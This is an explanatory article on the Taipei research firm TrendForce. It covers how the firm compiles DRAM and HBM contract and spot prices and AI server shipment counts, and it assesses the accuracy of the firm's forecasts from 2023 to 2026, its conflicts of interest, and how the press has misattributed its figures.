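# TrendForce: its figures on memory, AI servers and chip-making capacity, and how accurate they proved

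## What is TrendForce, and where do its numbers come from?

TrendForce is a market research firm in Taipei that estimates prices, shipments and production capacity across the electronics industry. It began with computer memory, still its best-known field, and now also covers chip-making, AI servers, display panels, LEDs and solar power. The company reports on its *About Us* page that it has more than 200 staff and that over 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies.

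People who follow AI quote TrendForce because the makers of AI hardware publish little about quantities and prices. Nvidia reports its revenue but gives no regular count of chips by model. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron do not disclose what each customer pays for memory. Anyone who wants to know how fast the world is adding AI computing power has to work from estimates, and TrendForce publishes them often, in English, with the headline figures free.

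### From wafer to data center

An AI server runs on AI chips, which are processors built for AI work. Each is either a GPU, mostly Nvidia's, or an ASIC, a chip designed for one kind of task, such as Google's TPU. Nvidia and Google design these chips and have them made by foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce tracks chip manufacturing through the foundries' quarterly revenue.

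Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They also stack DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. TrendForce estimates memory prices, supply and the share of production that HBM takes up. It estimates that HBM accounted for about 18% of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and forecasts 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. HBM's share of the memory bits they supply is much lower, at roughly 8%, 9% and 13% on those dates. A wafer used for HBM therefore yields well under half the bits of an ordinary one, which is why the AI boom squeezes the supply of memory for PCs and phones.

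TSMC then joins the AI chip and its HBM on one base, using a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Analysts count CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. TrendForce makes its own estimates, though some of the packaging figures attributed to it come from Taiwanese newspapers.

Contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers for big data center operators, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a Bloomberg story that TrendForce News (2026) summarised in August. For this step, TrendForce estimates shipments of servers and of AI servers, a category that each research firm defines for itself. The server figures also feed the memory forecasts, so an error in one series can affect the other. In September 2025, TrendForce announced in its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) that it would raise its 2026 forecasts for servers and for DRAM demand at the same time, both because of AI expansion.

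The buyers at the end of the chain are mostly cloud providers, the companies that run large data centers ("CSPs" in TrendForce's writing). TrendForce adds up their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, including servers. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that this spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share will grow from 47% to 68% between those years. If cloud providers spend $100 in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. All of the forecast growth in 2027 therefore comes from memory, partly because of higher prices, while spending on everything else falls slightly.

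### A trading platform that became a research firm

Kevin Lin founded DRAMeXchange in 2000 as an online business-to-business platform for memory. The year before, he had started Auction King, a Taiwanese shopping and auction site whose parent company eBay bought in 2002. Research divisions for other industries followed: WitsView for displays in 2004, LEDinside in 2007 and EnergyTrend for solar power in 2010. In January 2015 TrendForce acquired Topology Research Institute, an older firm that covers telecommunications, cars and other applications of electronics. According to TrendForce's own list of milestones, its news site, TrendForce News, dates from 2023.

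DRAMeXchange is now TrendForce's memory division. According to its *Price Information Center*, it still runs its own trading department, so its quotes for common chips are based mainly on actual transactions.

### Spot prices and contract prices

Memory has a contract price, which a large buyer negotiates with a memory maker for a month or a quarter, and a spot price, which a chip fetches for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* estimates that only about 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market. Most of that goes to module makers such as Kingston and ADATA, which mount chips on memory sticks. The biggest module makers deal directly with the manufacturers, but DRAMeXchange takes its quotes mainly from the secondary market of brokers, agents and distributors, so its spot prices mostly reflect one part of an already small market.

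DRAMeXchange updates spot prices three times each weekday and gives a high, a low and an average for every session. The table for 24 April 2024 in TrendForce's *DRAM (Index)* (2024) lists one common chip (DDR4, 8 gigabits) as trading between $1.74 and $2.00, with an average of $1.792. For chips that seldom trade, DRAMeXchange also consults buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices.

Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. In July 2019, spot prices rose 24% on average, while the contract price of a mainstream PC memory product fell 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) attributed the rise to news and the fall to supply and demand, and judged the spot market too small to noticeably reduce memory makers' unsold stock.

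For contract prices, DRAMeXchange surveys buyers and sellers, chiefly PC makers about what they bought and memory makers about what they sold, then applies its own "observation and verification". Because the individual prices are confidential, it publishes only the highest, the lowest and the average. It updates contract prices monthly for DRAM, NAND flash (the storage memory in solid-state drives and phones) and server memory modules, and quarterly for phone memory and data-center drives.

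An average contract price is thus one number for one product in one month. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged $27.50 in October 2026, up 5.77% from $26 in September, according to *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社. In July 2019, 8 giga*bytes* of memory, which takes eight such chips, cost $25.50, less than a single chip cost in October 2026.

DRAMeXchange is less clear about how it calculates the average from the survey. It defines the average as "the average of all prices", which sounds like a simple mean in which a small order counts as much as a huge one, but it doesn't say whether it weights by volume. It also leaves out special deals that sellers make with a limited group of strategic customers. That exclusion probably mattered less when PC makers were the most closely watched buyers. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*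 (2026) reported that several American cloud providers had signed multi-year agreements restricting price rises by July 2026. By December, the price caps in such agreements covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce figures relayed in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). DRAMeXchange doesn't explain whether these agreements count as special deals. Its list of contract buyers still consists of PC makers, phone brands and makers of memory cards and USB drives.

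TrendForce forecasts the next quarter's price change from the quarter before as a range five percentage points wide. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reproduced TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, in which conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) rises 10–15%, DRAM including HBM rises 15–20%, and PC DRAM rises 13–18%. A newspaper that drops the qualifier could report any of these as TrendForce's DRAM price forecast. None is comparable with the 5.77% above, which is one chip's price change over one month.

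TrendForce attaches no probability to the band, so it is not a margin of error, and the whole band can shift. In late October 2025, while buyers and sellers were still negotiating that quarter's contracts, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% and warned that it would probably go higher.

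Most of the evidence about who relies on these prices is the firm's own description of its customers. DRAMeXchange claims more than 100,000 members, including the top DRAM makers, producers of PC peripherals, and securities and financial consulting firms. On a separate company page, it claims 500,000 subscribers for TrendForce as a whole. The division also computes a daily index, which multiplies the output of mainstream chips by their spot prices, for analysts and fund managers who follow the memory makers' shares. These descriptions cover chip makers, buyers and investors, but not governments. The closest link to government is a set of training courses that Topology ran in 2019 with subsidies from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which TrendForce mentioned in its twentieth-anniversary release. Those subsidies don't show that officials use the prices.

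### What the firm discloses about its method

TrendForce says that in its wider research, analysts first collect first-hand data from brand-name manufacturers, the contract firms that design and build for them, and leading suppliers. They then examine fundamentals such as production capacity and fabrication technology, and build models from their own findings and secondary sources. Finally, they use these models and the history of prices, supply and demand to make forecasts.

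This is a reasonable way to study an industry that keeps its prices secret, but it is nearly all the firm tells the public about its methods. Neither its account of its research nor DRAMeXchange's notes on prices gives the number of companies surveyed, the response rate, the weighting, the treatment of conflicting answers, a margin of error or a record of how past forecasts turned out.

Some price-reporting firms do publish such rules. Fastmarkets' *Methodology Guide International 2024* (2024), which covers the company's Random Lengths prices, has separate sections on data verification, weighting, the exclusion of data, the use of judgement and the correction of published prices. Published rules let an outsider see what kind of error is likely, though they don't guarantee that a price is right.

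Outsiders can compare TrendForce's figures with those of other firms. TrendForce put the DRAM industry's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at over $192.6 billion, while its rival Counterpoint put it at nearly $200 billion, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported. The two figures are close, but revenue is relatively easy to estimate because the big memory makers publish their accounts and both firms can start from them. Agreement on revenue is little evidence that TrendForce's figures for shipments or packaging capacity are accurate, since no company reports those in full.

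### Selling to the industry it measures

TrendForce earns money from the companies it studies. Its 12-page report *2026 AI Server Market Trends* sells for $2,000, and an old price report, *DRAM Contract Price 2H Dec_2012* (2012), is listed at $7,500. Members pay partly to see data early. Silver members see spot prices ten to twenty minutes before everyone else, and a TrendForce membership kit (2021) offers gold members downloads of both contract and spot prices. Quarterly forecasts also reach customers first. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists the paid forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 with a date of 24 September, six days before the public got the headline numbers.

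A memory maker can be a source for TrendForce's figures, their subject and a paying customer. It also has an interest in what they show, because a seller negotiates more easily when buyers expect prices to rise. Buyers have the opposite interest, and TrendForce questions both sides, which gives some protection against bias.

None of this is evidence that TrendForce deliberately skews its numbers. Customers who negotiate memory contracts would notice if TrendForce's average price were far from what they had just paid, and they would have little reason to renew their subscriptions. But this check works best for last month's contract price, and much less well for next year's AI server shipments, which no single customer can see in full.

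### Three outputs under one name

TrendForce publishes paid reports, free press releases containing some of its research team's estimates, and a news site called TrendForce News. The news site summarises what other outlets have published, and each article carries a notice that the site "operates independently from our research team".

TrendForce separates its own research from its news reporting, but a hurried reader can miss the distinction. In January 2026 TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK Reportedly Hike Server DRAM Prices 60-70%* (2026) relayed a report from the Korean newspaper Hankyung. The 60–70% was the increase Samsung and SK hynix had reportedly asked of big customers, and TrendForce's analysts did not produce the figure. Other articles mix the two kinds of material. TrendForce News' *SK hynix 2026 Outlook* (2026) draws on a company statement, a Korean business paper and TrendForce's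 own research on the narrowing price gap between HBM and ordinary memory. The headlines help a little, since those on press releases usually end with "Says TrendForce", while those on the news site begin with the word "News" in brackets.

TrendForce can publish the same finding through all three channels. In the summer of 2026 its research team concluded that Nvidia was weighing four HBM configurations for Rubin Ultra, an upcoming AI chip, because memory was short. Customers could buy this finding in a four-page report, *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens*. TrendForce made it public on 4 August in a press release, *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). TrendForce News then attributed it to Polinews, which had been citing TrendForce. Someone who collected all of these might think that several sources agreed, when the finding came only from TrendForce.

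### Whose 20%?

The same confusion led to a wrong number in October 2026. TrendForce had published its fourth-quarter forecast on 30 September, and the Chinese business site Jiemian (界面新闻) reported it that afternoon in *机构：AI服务器增量需求支撑第四季度存储器合约价涨势* (2026). The figure for conventional DRAM was the 10–15% given above.

Three weeks later, on the morning of 21 October, the technology site IT之家 (ITHome) published *AI“吃内存”，DRAM四季度价格还要涨20%* (2026). The article said TrendForce, "citing multiple reports", put the fourth-quarter rise in DRAM prices at about 20%, after about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. One of its charts was credited to Money Today, a Korean outlet. Within the hour, the financial portal 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) published a shorter version, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Its headline attributes the 20% to an "institution", and the only one named in the text is TrendForce.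 The first sentence still mentions the other reports, but anyone who read only the headline would have wrongly taken the 20% as TrendForce's own forecast.

TrendForce's own forecasts for the same quarters look quite different. They come from *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and the release of 30 September.

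| Quarter of 2026 | TrendForce's own forecast, conventional DRAM | Figure relayed from other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 58–63% | about 80% |
| Third | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | about 20% |

The relayed series may cover a different mix of products, so the gaps do not prove that either column is wrong. They do show that the two columns cannot be combined into one series. On 28 October, 金融界's *DRAM涨价踩刹车！Q4涨幅从80%骤降至20%* (2026) combined them anyway. It quoted TrendForce's real forecast, 10–15% without HBM and 15–20% with it, then compared it with the 80% and 40% and announced that price rises had slowed sharply. The mismatch is hard to notice because the top of the range with HBM happens to be 20%.

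TrendForce's own figures show little slowing in DRAM price growth between the third and fourth quarters. The rise for conventional DRAM went from 13–18% to 10–15%, but with HBM included, it accelerated from 8–13% to 15–20%. TrendForce had not raised its fourth-quarter figure for conventional DRAM to 20% in the meantime. It gave 10–15% again at a roadshow in Seoul on 18 November, covered in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and repeated the figure on 1 December.

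## How well did it forecast memory prices and HBM?

TrendForce has usually got the direction of memory prices right but underestimated how far they would move. Its two worst misses were in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when AI demand turned a firm market into a severe shortage.

The table gives TrendForce's first forecast of the change in contract prices for selected quarters, its revisions, and the last figure it published. The rows for 2023 and 2024 cover all DRAM, and the later ones leave out HBM.

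| Quarter | First forecast | Revisions | Last reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Q23 | down 10–15% | down 13–18% (May 2023) | down 13–18% |
| 2Q24 | up 3–8% | up 13–18% (May 2024) | up 13–18% |
| 3Q25 | up 10–15% | none | up 10–15% |
| 4Q25 | up 8–13% | up 18–23% (29 October), up 45–50% (by 27 November) | up 45–50% |
| 1Q26 | up 55–60% | up 90–95% (2 February) | up 93–98% |
| 2Q26 | up 58–63% | none | no final figure |
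| 3Q26 | up 13–18% | none | up 13–18% (30 September estimate) |
| 4Q26 | up 10–15% | none by 1 December | quarter not over |

For the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce first expected a rise of 8–13%. By late November it had raised this to 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). Evertiq (2026) later relayed the same range as the outcome. The final forecast was therefore right, but more than half the quarter had passed by then.

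The next quarter went much the same way. On 5 January, TrendForce forecast a price increase of 55–60% in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). It raised the forecast to 90–95% four weeks later in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), and in June it reported an actual increase of 93–98% in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

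Both first forecasts were 37 or 38 percentage points too low. A buyer who relied on both would have budgeted for a rise of about 67–81% over the two quarters. Prices nearly tripled, rising by 180–197%.

Other analysts also underestimated the rise in memory prices. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reported in April that prices had risen above what analysts had modelled as the absolute ceiling.

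Every DRAM revision in the table moved the figure further in the direction prices were already going. TrendForce underestimated the fall in 2023 and the rises in 2024, 2025 and early 2026. This looks like ordinary caution about extreme numbers, and it doesn't fit well with the suspicion that the firm inflates its forecasts to help the memory makers who pay it. The 2023 error suited sellers, but a seller negotiating in autumn 2025 would have wanted a far higher first forecast than 8–13%.

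TrendForce also underestimated the rise in NAND flash prices, raising its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 33–38% to 55–60%. When the market weakened, its forecasts were too high instead. It first forecast a 15–20% rise in NAND prices for the fourth quarter of 2026, then cut this to 8–13% in November, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026). In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026) forecast that NAND supply would loosen in the second half of 2027. By November, TrendForce expected prices to start falling in the first quarter of that year, because Chinese cloud providers had cut their orders for solid-state drives by more than American ones were adding, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026).

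### Checking the outcomes against revenue

The outcomes above come from TrendForce's own price surveys, so they don't test its forecasts independently. Revenue offers a rough outside check. TrendForce estimates that DRAM revenue rose 81% to $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint estimates that it rose 80% to nearly $100 billion, according to TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. Growth that large in one quarter has to come mostly from higher prices, so the near-doubling of prices that TrendForce reported is believable.

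The second-quarter forecast also fits the reported results. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives no final price change, but it attributes the revenue growth to sharply higher contract prices and says shipments grew modestly. A price rise of about 58–63% for conventional DRAM, with HBM rising less, would produce roughly that revenue growth.

The third-quarter figures are harder to reconcile. In September, TrendForce estimated price rises of 13–18% without HBM and 8–13% with it. DRAM revenue then rose 24.5% to $192.6 billion, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). If average prices including HBM rose only 8–13%, shipments must have grown by 10–15%, yet TrendForce had expected only modest growth. Counterpoint put shipment growth at about 4%, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If that is growth over the previous quarter, the average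 price rose by around 20%.

The 13–18% forecast was probably too low. Part of the gap could come from the makers selling more of their expensive products, which raises the average price even if no single price goes up. But American cloud providers also placed extra orders after signing their long-term agreements, and TrendForce says those orders pushed up conventional DRAM prices.

### The outlook a year ahead

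TrendForce's longer forecasts have been less accurate than its quarterly ones. In November 2024 it expected DRAM output to grow 25% in 2025 and price momentum to weaken. Prices softened at the start of 2025, but the year ended in a shortage.

As late as 10 September 2025, TrendForce told customers in a bulletin that it still expected DRAM prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than it had forecast before. Conventional DRAM prices instead nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. TrendForce had raised its demand forecasts because of AI in the same bulletin, so it identified the cause of the price rise but still got the direction wrong.

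TrendForce also had to raise its estimates of total memory revenue to keep up with the market. In January, TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026) put combined DRAM and NAND revenue at $551.6 billion for 2026. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised this to $889.3 billion. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports TrendForce's latest forecasts for 2027, which have DRAM revenue growing 69% to $1,153 billion and NAND revenue growing 29% to $419.3 billion. These imply 2026 revenue of about $682 billion for DRAM and $325 billion for NAND, or about $1,007 billion in total. TrendForce's estimate for 2026 thus grew by more than 80% in ten months.

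As headlines reported in November, TrendForce cut its 2027 forecast, to $1,572 billion. That is still 23% above its May forecast, so TrendForce must have published or circulated a higher one in between. Anyone comparing 2027 forecasts across articles needs to know the date of each forecast.

For prices in 2027, TrendForce's roadshow in Seoul on 18 November gave a path for conventional DRAM that flattens out:

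| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise |
|---|---|
| First | 5–10% |
| Second | 3–8% |
| Third | 0–5% |
| Fourth | 0–5% |

Compounded, this would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects smaller rises through the first quarter and stable prices from about the middle of the year, EconoTimes reported. The two firms disagree mainly about how soon prices will stop rising, and neither expects them to fall.

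A gentle path like this is compatible with DRAM revenue growing 69%, because most of that growth is already in place. The first three quarters of 2026 brought in $444 billion, which leaves about $238 billion for the fourth if the year is to reach $682 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $952 billion, 40% more than 2026, before any further rise in prices or shipments. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on prices staying where they are. If they fell back, as they have after earlier booms, revenue could fall short of the forecast by hundreds of billions of dollars.

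### Will memory take 68% of cloud spending?

On 25 August 2026, TrendForce forecast that memory's share of cloud providers' capital spending would rise from 47% to 68% in a year. That rise is striking enough to check against the firm's other figures.

Three weeks earlier, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) had put the capital spending of nine companies, five American and four Chinese, at more than $886.7 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. If the two releases cover the same companies, their memory spending would be about $417 billion in 2026 and $884 billion in 2027. The table compares those amounts with three forecasts of worldwide memory spending, including one from the research firm Gartner (2026).

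| Forecast of total memory revenue | 2026 | 2027 | Nine companies' share, 2026 | Nine companies' share, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May | $889bn | $1,283bn | 47% | 69% |
| Gartner, August | $837bn | $1,076bn | 50% | 82% |
| TrendForce, November | $1,007bn | $1,572bn | 41% | 56% |

The 2026 figure is plausible. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules make up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026, and these nine companies are the largest buyers of servers. But they don't buy every server, and the comparison is rough because cloud providers often buy memory as part of a finished server or AI chip. TrendForce doesn't explain whether it counts that memory at the memory maker's price or the higher price the cloud provider pays.

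The 2027 figure is much harder to believe. If Gartner's total is right, nine companies would buy more than four-fifths of the world's memory, leaving less than $200 billion for all phones, PCs, cars and other data centers. TrendForce's own November total is higher, which makes their share smaller, but the nine would still account for over 80% of the growth in memory revenue between 2026 and 2027.

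These totals also imply that spending on everything except memory drops from about $470 billion to $416 billion, yet the release of 3 August forecasts that spending will expand into liquid cooling, networking and power equipment in 2027. The later release assumes faster growth in spending for 2026, 98% instead of 90%, but that hardly resolves the conflict because it also raises the memory bill.

TrendForce seems to have seen the difficulty, as it suggested that cloud providers might raise their budgets again to get the AI chips they want, or design systems that use less memory. Either response would pull the share below 68%. The figure also depends on HBM contract prices that "could still rise by 70–140%" in 2027, which is a very wide range. TrendForce published it before Chinese cloud providers began cutting their orders. The figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen if prices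 rose as forecast and buyers didn't react, so it is a useful warning about costs but a poor guide to how much will be left for AI chips.

### HBM: from scarce luxury to the cheaper bargain

TrendForce's early HBM forecasts, like its price forecasts, were too low. In May 2023 it expected demand for HBM to grow 30% in 2024, but in May 2024 it put that year's growth at nearly 200%. The later figure implies more than twice as much demand in 2024 as the earlier one, so an analyst who used the earlier one to estimate how many AI chips the industry could build that year would have been too low by the same factor.

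HBM makes up a larger share of memory makers' income than of their output. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that it would account for 5% of DRAM output that year and 21% of DRAM's value. Those shares imply that a bit of HBM would bring in about five times as much as a bit of other DRAM (21 ÷ 5, divided by 79 ÷ 95). HBM's price was higher because stacking the chips is difficult, few companies can do it, and Nvidia was willing to pay.

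That premium shrank quickly once ordinary DRAM ran short. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, according to TrendForce, while conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but total DRAM revenue grew to 4.7 times its earlier level, so HBM's share must have fallen by more than half. This drop doesn't indicate weak demand for AI chips, since makers sold more HBM than ever that year.

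In October 2025, TrendForce forecast that DDR5, the current standard for ordinary server and PC memory, would become more profitable than HBM3e in 2026. The results of SK hynix, which has the highest proportion of HBM in its shipments, fit that forecast. Its DRAM revenue grew 62.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 93.4% at Samsung and 81.6% at Micron. In the second quarter it grew 37.9%, while the other two each grew more than 60%. These figures measure revenue, not profit, but TrendForce attributed the gap to HBM prices holding down SK hynix's average selling price.

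Buyers may now have to make up the difference. TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. HBM4 would cost 1.6 to 2.9 times that average. This is well below the fivefold premium of 2024, even though HBM prices would be rising steeply.

### Samsung, SK hynix and the HBM calls

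TrendForce and Counterpoint agree closely on each company's share of DRAM revenue. For the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce puts Samsung at 37.8%, SK hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%. Counterpoint puts them at 38%, 29% and 21%.

These shares are a poor guide to who leads in HBM. According to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and TrendForce's earlier release, SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 28.8% in the first quarter to 24.9% in the second, largely because it sold so much HBM while ordinary memory was soaring. To judge who leads in HBM, TrendForce has to rely on what suppliers and customers tell it, and its best-known mistake came from this kind of work.

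On 3 September 2024, TrendForce said Samsung's 8-layer HBM3e, a stack of eight memory chips, had passed Nvidia's tests and was shipping for the H200, then one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. But in early October Samsung said its HBM3e business with a major customer was running late, and at the end of that month it said only that it had completed an important stage of the customer's testing. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Nvidia had approved the memory in December, for less powerful chips made for the Chinese market. By that account, TrendForce was about three months early and named the wrong Nvidia product.

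TrendForce's claim is partly defensible because Reuters had also reported in August 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the same memory had passed Nvidia's tests. Testing also happens in stages, and a supplier that has cleared one of them may describe itself as approved. But Reuters expected deliveries to start only in the fourth quarter, while TrendForce stated without any hedge that shipments were already under way.

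In 2026 TrendForce again shifted its forecasts in Samsung's favor, this time for HBM4, cutting its expectations for SK hynix's volumes over the year and raising those for Samsung. The evidence for the shift is better than it was in 2024. TrendForce says an early start on HBM4 production helped Samsung's shipments grow the fastest of the three big makers' in the second quarter, and growing HBM4 sales lifted Samsung's average price in the third. Counterpoint separately reports good customer feedback on Samsung's HBM4 and expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

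## How many AI servers does it count, and did its forecasts hold?

TrendForce's growth rates imply that about 2.8 million AI servers will ship in 2026. In May 2023 it forecast 2.37 million, about 15% fewer. That is respectable for a forecast made three years ahead in a market that changed so much. However, the count is a poor guide to computing power, because a server sold in 2026 can do far more computation than one sold in 2023, and research firms disagree about what counts as an AI server.

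### Two definitions in twelve weeks

TrendForce's *Shipments of AI Servers Will Climb at CAGR of 10.8%*, published on 8 March 2023, estimated that AI servers made up almost 1% of the servers shipped in 2022. It expected AI server shipments to grow 8% in 2023 and 10.8% a year through 2026. On 30 May, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* put growth for 2023 at 38.4%, far above the 8% expected in March. Clarke's *AI server shipments to leap up 40% in 2023* gives the unit figures from TrendForce's chart as 855,000 in 2022, 1.18 million in 2023 and 2.37 million in 2026.

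Part of the difference comes from the definition. The March count covered servers with general-purpose GPUs, and the May count covered servers with GPUs, ASICs or FPGAs (chips that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture). In May, TrendForce put AI servers at nearly 9% of all servers shipped in 2023, which implies a total market of about 13 million. In a market that size, the March share for 2022, almost 1%, would be roughly 130,000 machines, so the May figure for 2022 is more than six times the March one. Because 2022 was already over, that jump must come from the new definition, perhaps with better data, and not from a better outlook.

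Adding ASICs and FPGAs doesn't seem enough to explain it. In May, TrendForce also put Nvidia's GPUs at 60–70% of the AI server market, which would be at least 700,000 servers in 2023. The March count must have left out most of those. The omitted servers were probably cheaper machines, such as the ones with two to four GPUs that TrendForce mentioned in its May release for use outside big data centers.

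TrendForce also raised its growth forecast, from 8% in March to about 50% in May. The May forecast covered servers carrying the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, a group close to the one it had counted in March.

The May release also exists in two versions. The original Business Wire copy gives yearly growth of 22% from 2022 to 2026, while the copy on TrendForce's own site now gives 29%, with no note about the change. The 29% figure fits the chart, since 855,000 servers growing 29% a year for four years comes to 2.37 million. Anyone who calculates from the Business Wire copy will get 1.89 million for 2026, which is a fifth too low.

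### The forecasts since then

The table gives TrendForce's later figures for growth in AI server shipments, by the date it published them.

| Published | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 41.5% | | |
| January 2025 | 46% | nearly 28% | |
| February 2025 | 46% | nearly 28% (other cases: 20–25%, nearly 35%) | |
| October 2025 | | about 24% | over 20% |
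| January 2026 | | | over 28% |
| August 2026 | | | nearly 31% |

The forecast for 2023 held up. In July 2024, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* forecast 2024 shipments of 1.67 million, up 41.5%. That implies 1.18 million in 2023, the same number as in the May 2023 chart. Growth in 2024 was higher than forecast, at 46%, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025).

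TrendForce's 2025 forecast, by contrast, was too high. *AI Server Growth in 2025 Faces Uncertainties* (2025) set out three cases, the most likely being growth of nearly 28%. The worst case, 20–25%, assumed tighter American limits on chip exports to China, delays to Nvidia's new racks, and less demand for expensive hardware after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released an efficient model. By October TrendForce had cut its figure to about 24%. *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) attributes the lower figure to export restrictions and minor delays to new Nvidia products. TrendForce had identified these risks eight months earlier but thought them less likely than not.

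TrendForce has raised its 2026 forecast for AI server shipments twice, first in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) and again in August, citing stronger demand for Nvidia's racks from cloud providers and smaller data center operators.

Multiplying the chain gives the 2026 total:

1.18 million × 1.46 × 1.24 × 1.31 ≈ 2.80 million

The 2023 forecast was therefore about 15% too low. It also put AI servers' share of the whole market in 2026 at 15%, which was low by a similar margin compared with the 17% that TrendForce was forecasting by October 2025.

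But every number in this calculation is a TrendForce estimate, so it can show that the firm's figures are consistent but not that they are accurate. The calculation also assumes that each growth rate starts from the same base as the one before, and TrendForce does restate its bases. In December 2024, TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-4Q24* (2024) put all servers shipped that year at 13.7 million. Three months later, *AI Server Industry Analysis-1Q25* (2025) put the 2024 total at 14.6 million. The difference of 900,000 is more than half the number of AI servers in 2024.

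TrendForce's public forecasts for 2027 cover parts of the market. Its June *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that double-digit growth in server shipments will continue into that year. *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that shipments of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks will grow by more than 50%. In October, TrendForce forecast growth of more than 40% in server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips, according to TMTPost's *机构：预估服务器CPU今年出货增幅31%，2027年出货量有望增逾40%*.

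### Is a rack one server or eighteen?

A conventional AI server is a box with up to eight GPUs. Nvidia now sells much of its output as whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72. According to Lenovo Press, one GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs on 18 compute trays, each of which is roughly a server. A research firm can therefore count the rack as one server or as 18.

Counting servers by the tray instead of the rack can change the total by more than a whole year's growth. In early 2025, unnamed analysts expected Nvidia to ship 25,000–35,000 GB200 racks that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. Counted by the tray, that is 450,000–630,000 servers. TrendForce's figure for AI servers rose by about 410,000 between 2024 and 2025.

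TrendForce doesn't explain in its releases which rule it uses, but it probably counts trays. In its June bulletin, it has Nvidia's racks dominating AI server shipments in 2026. The Taiwanese research and news firm DIGITIMES forecasts in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) that Nvidia will ship 9.1 million high-end AI chips in 2027, up 18.2%, which implies about 7.7 million in 2026. Even if Nvidia put all of those into 72-GPU racks, they would fill only about 107,000 racks, far too few to dominate a count of 2.8 million. The same chips would fill about 1.9 million trays.

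### More computing power in each server

TrendForce estimated in October 2025 that the total value of AI servers would grow almost 48% that year and the number of units about 24%, which would make the average server about 19% more expensive. Dividing its total value by its unit count gives roughly $119,000 per server in 2024 and $142,000 in 2025.

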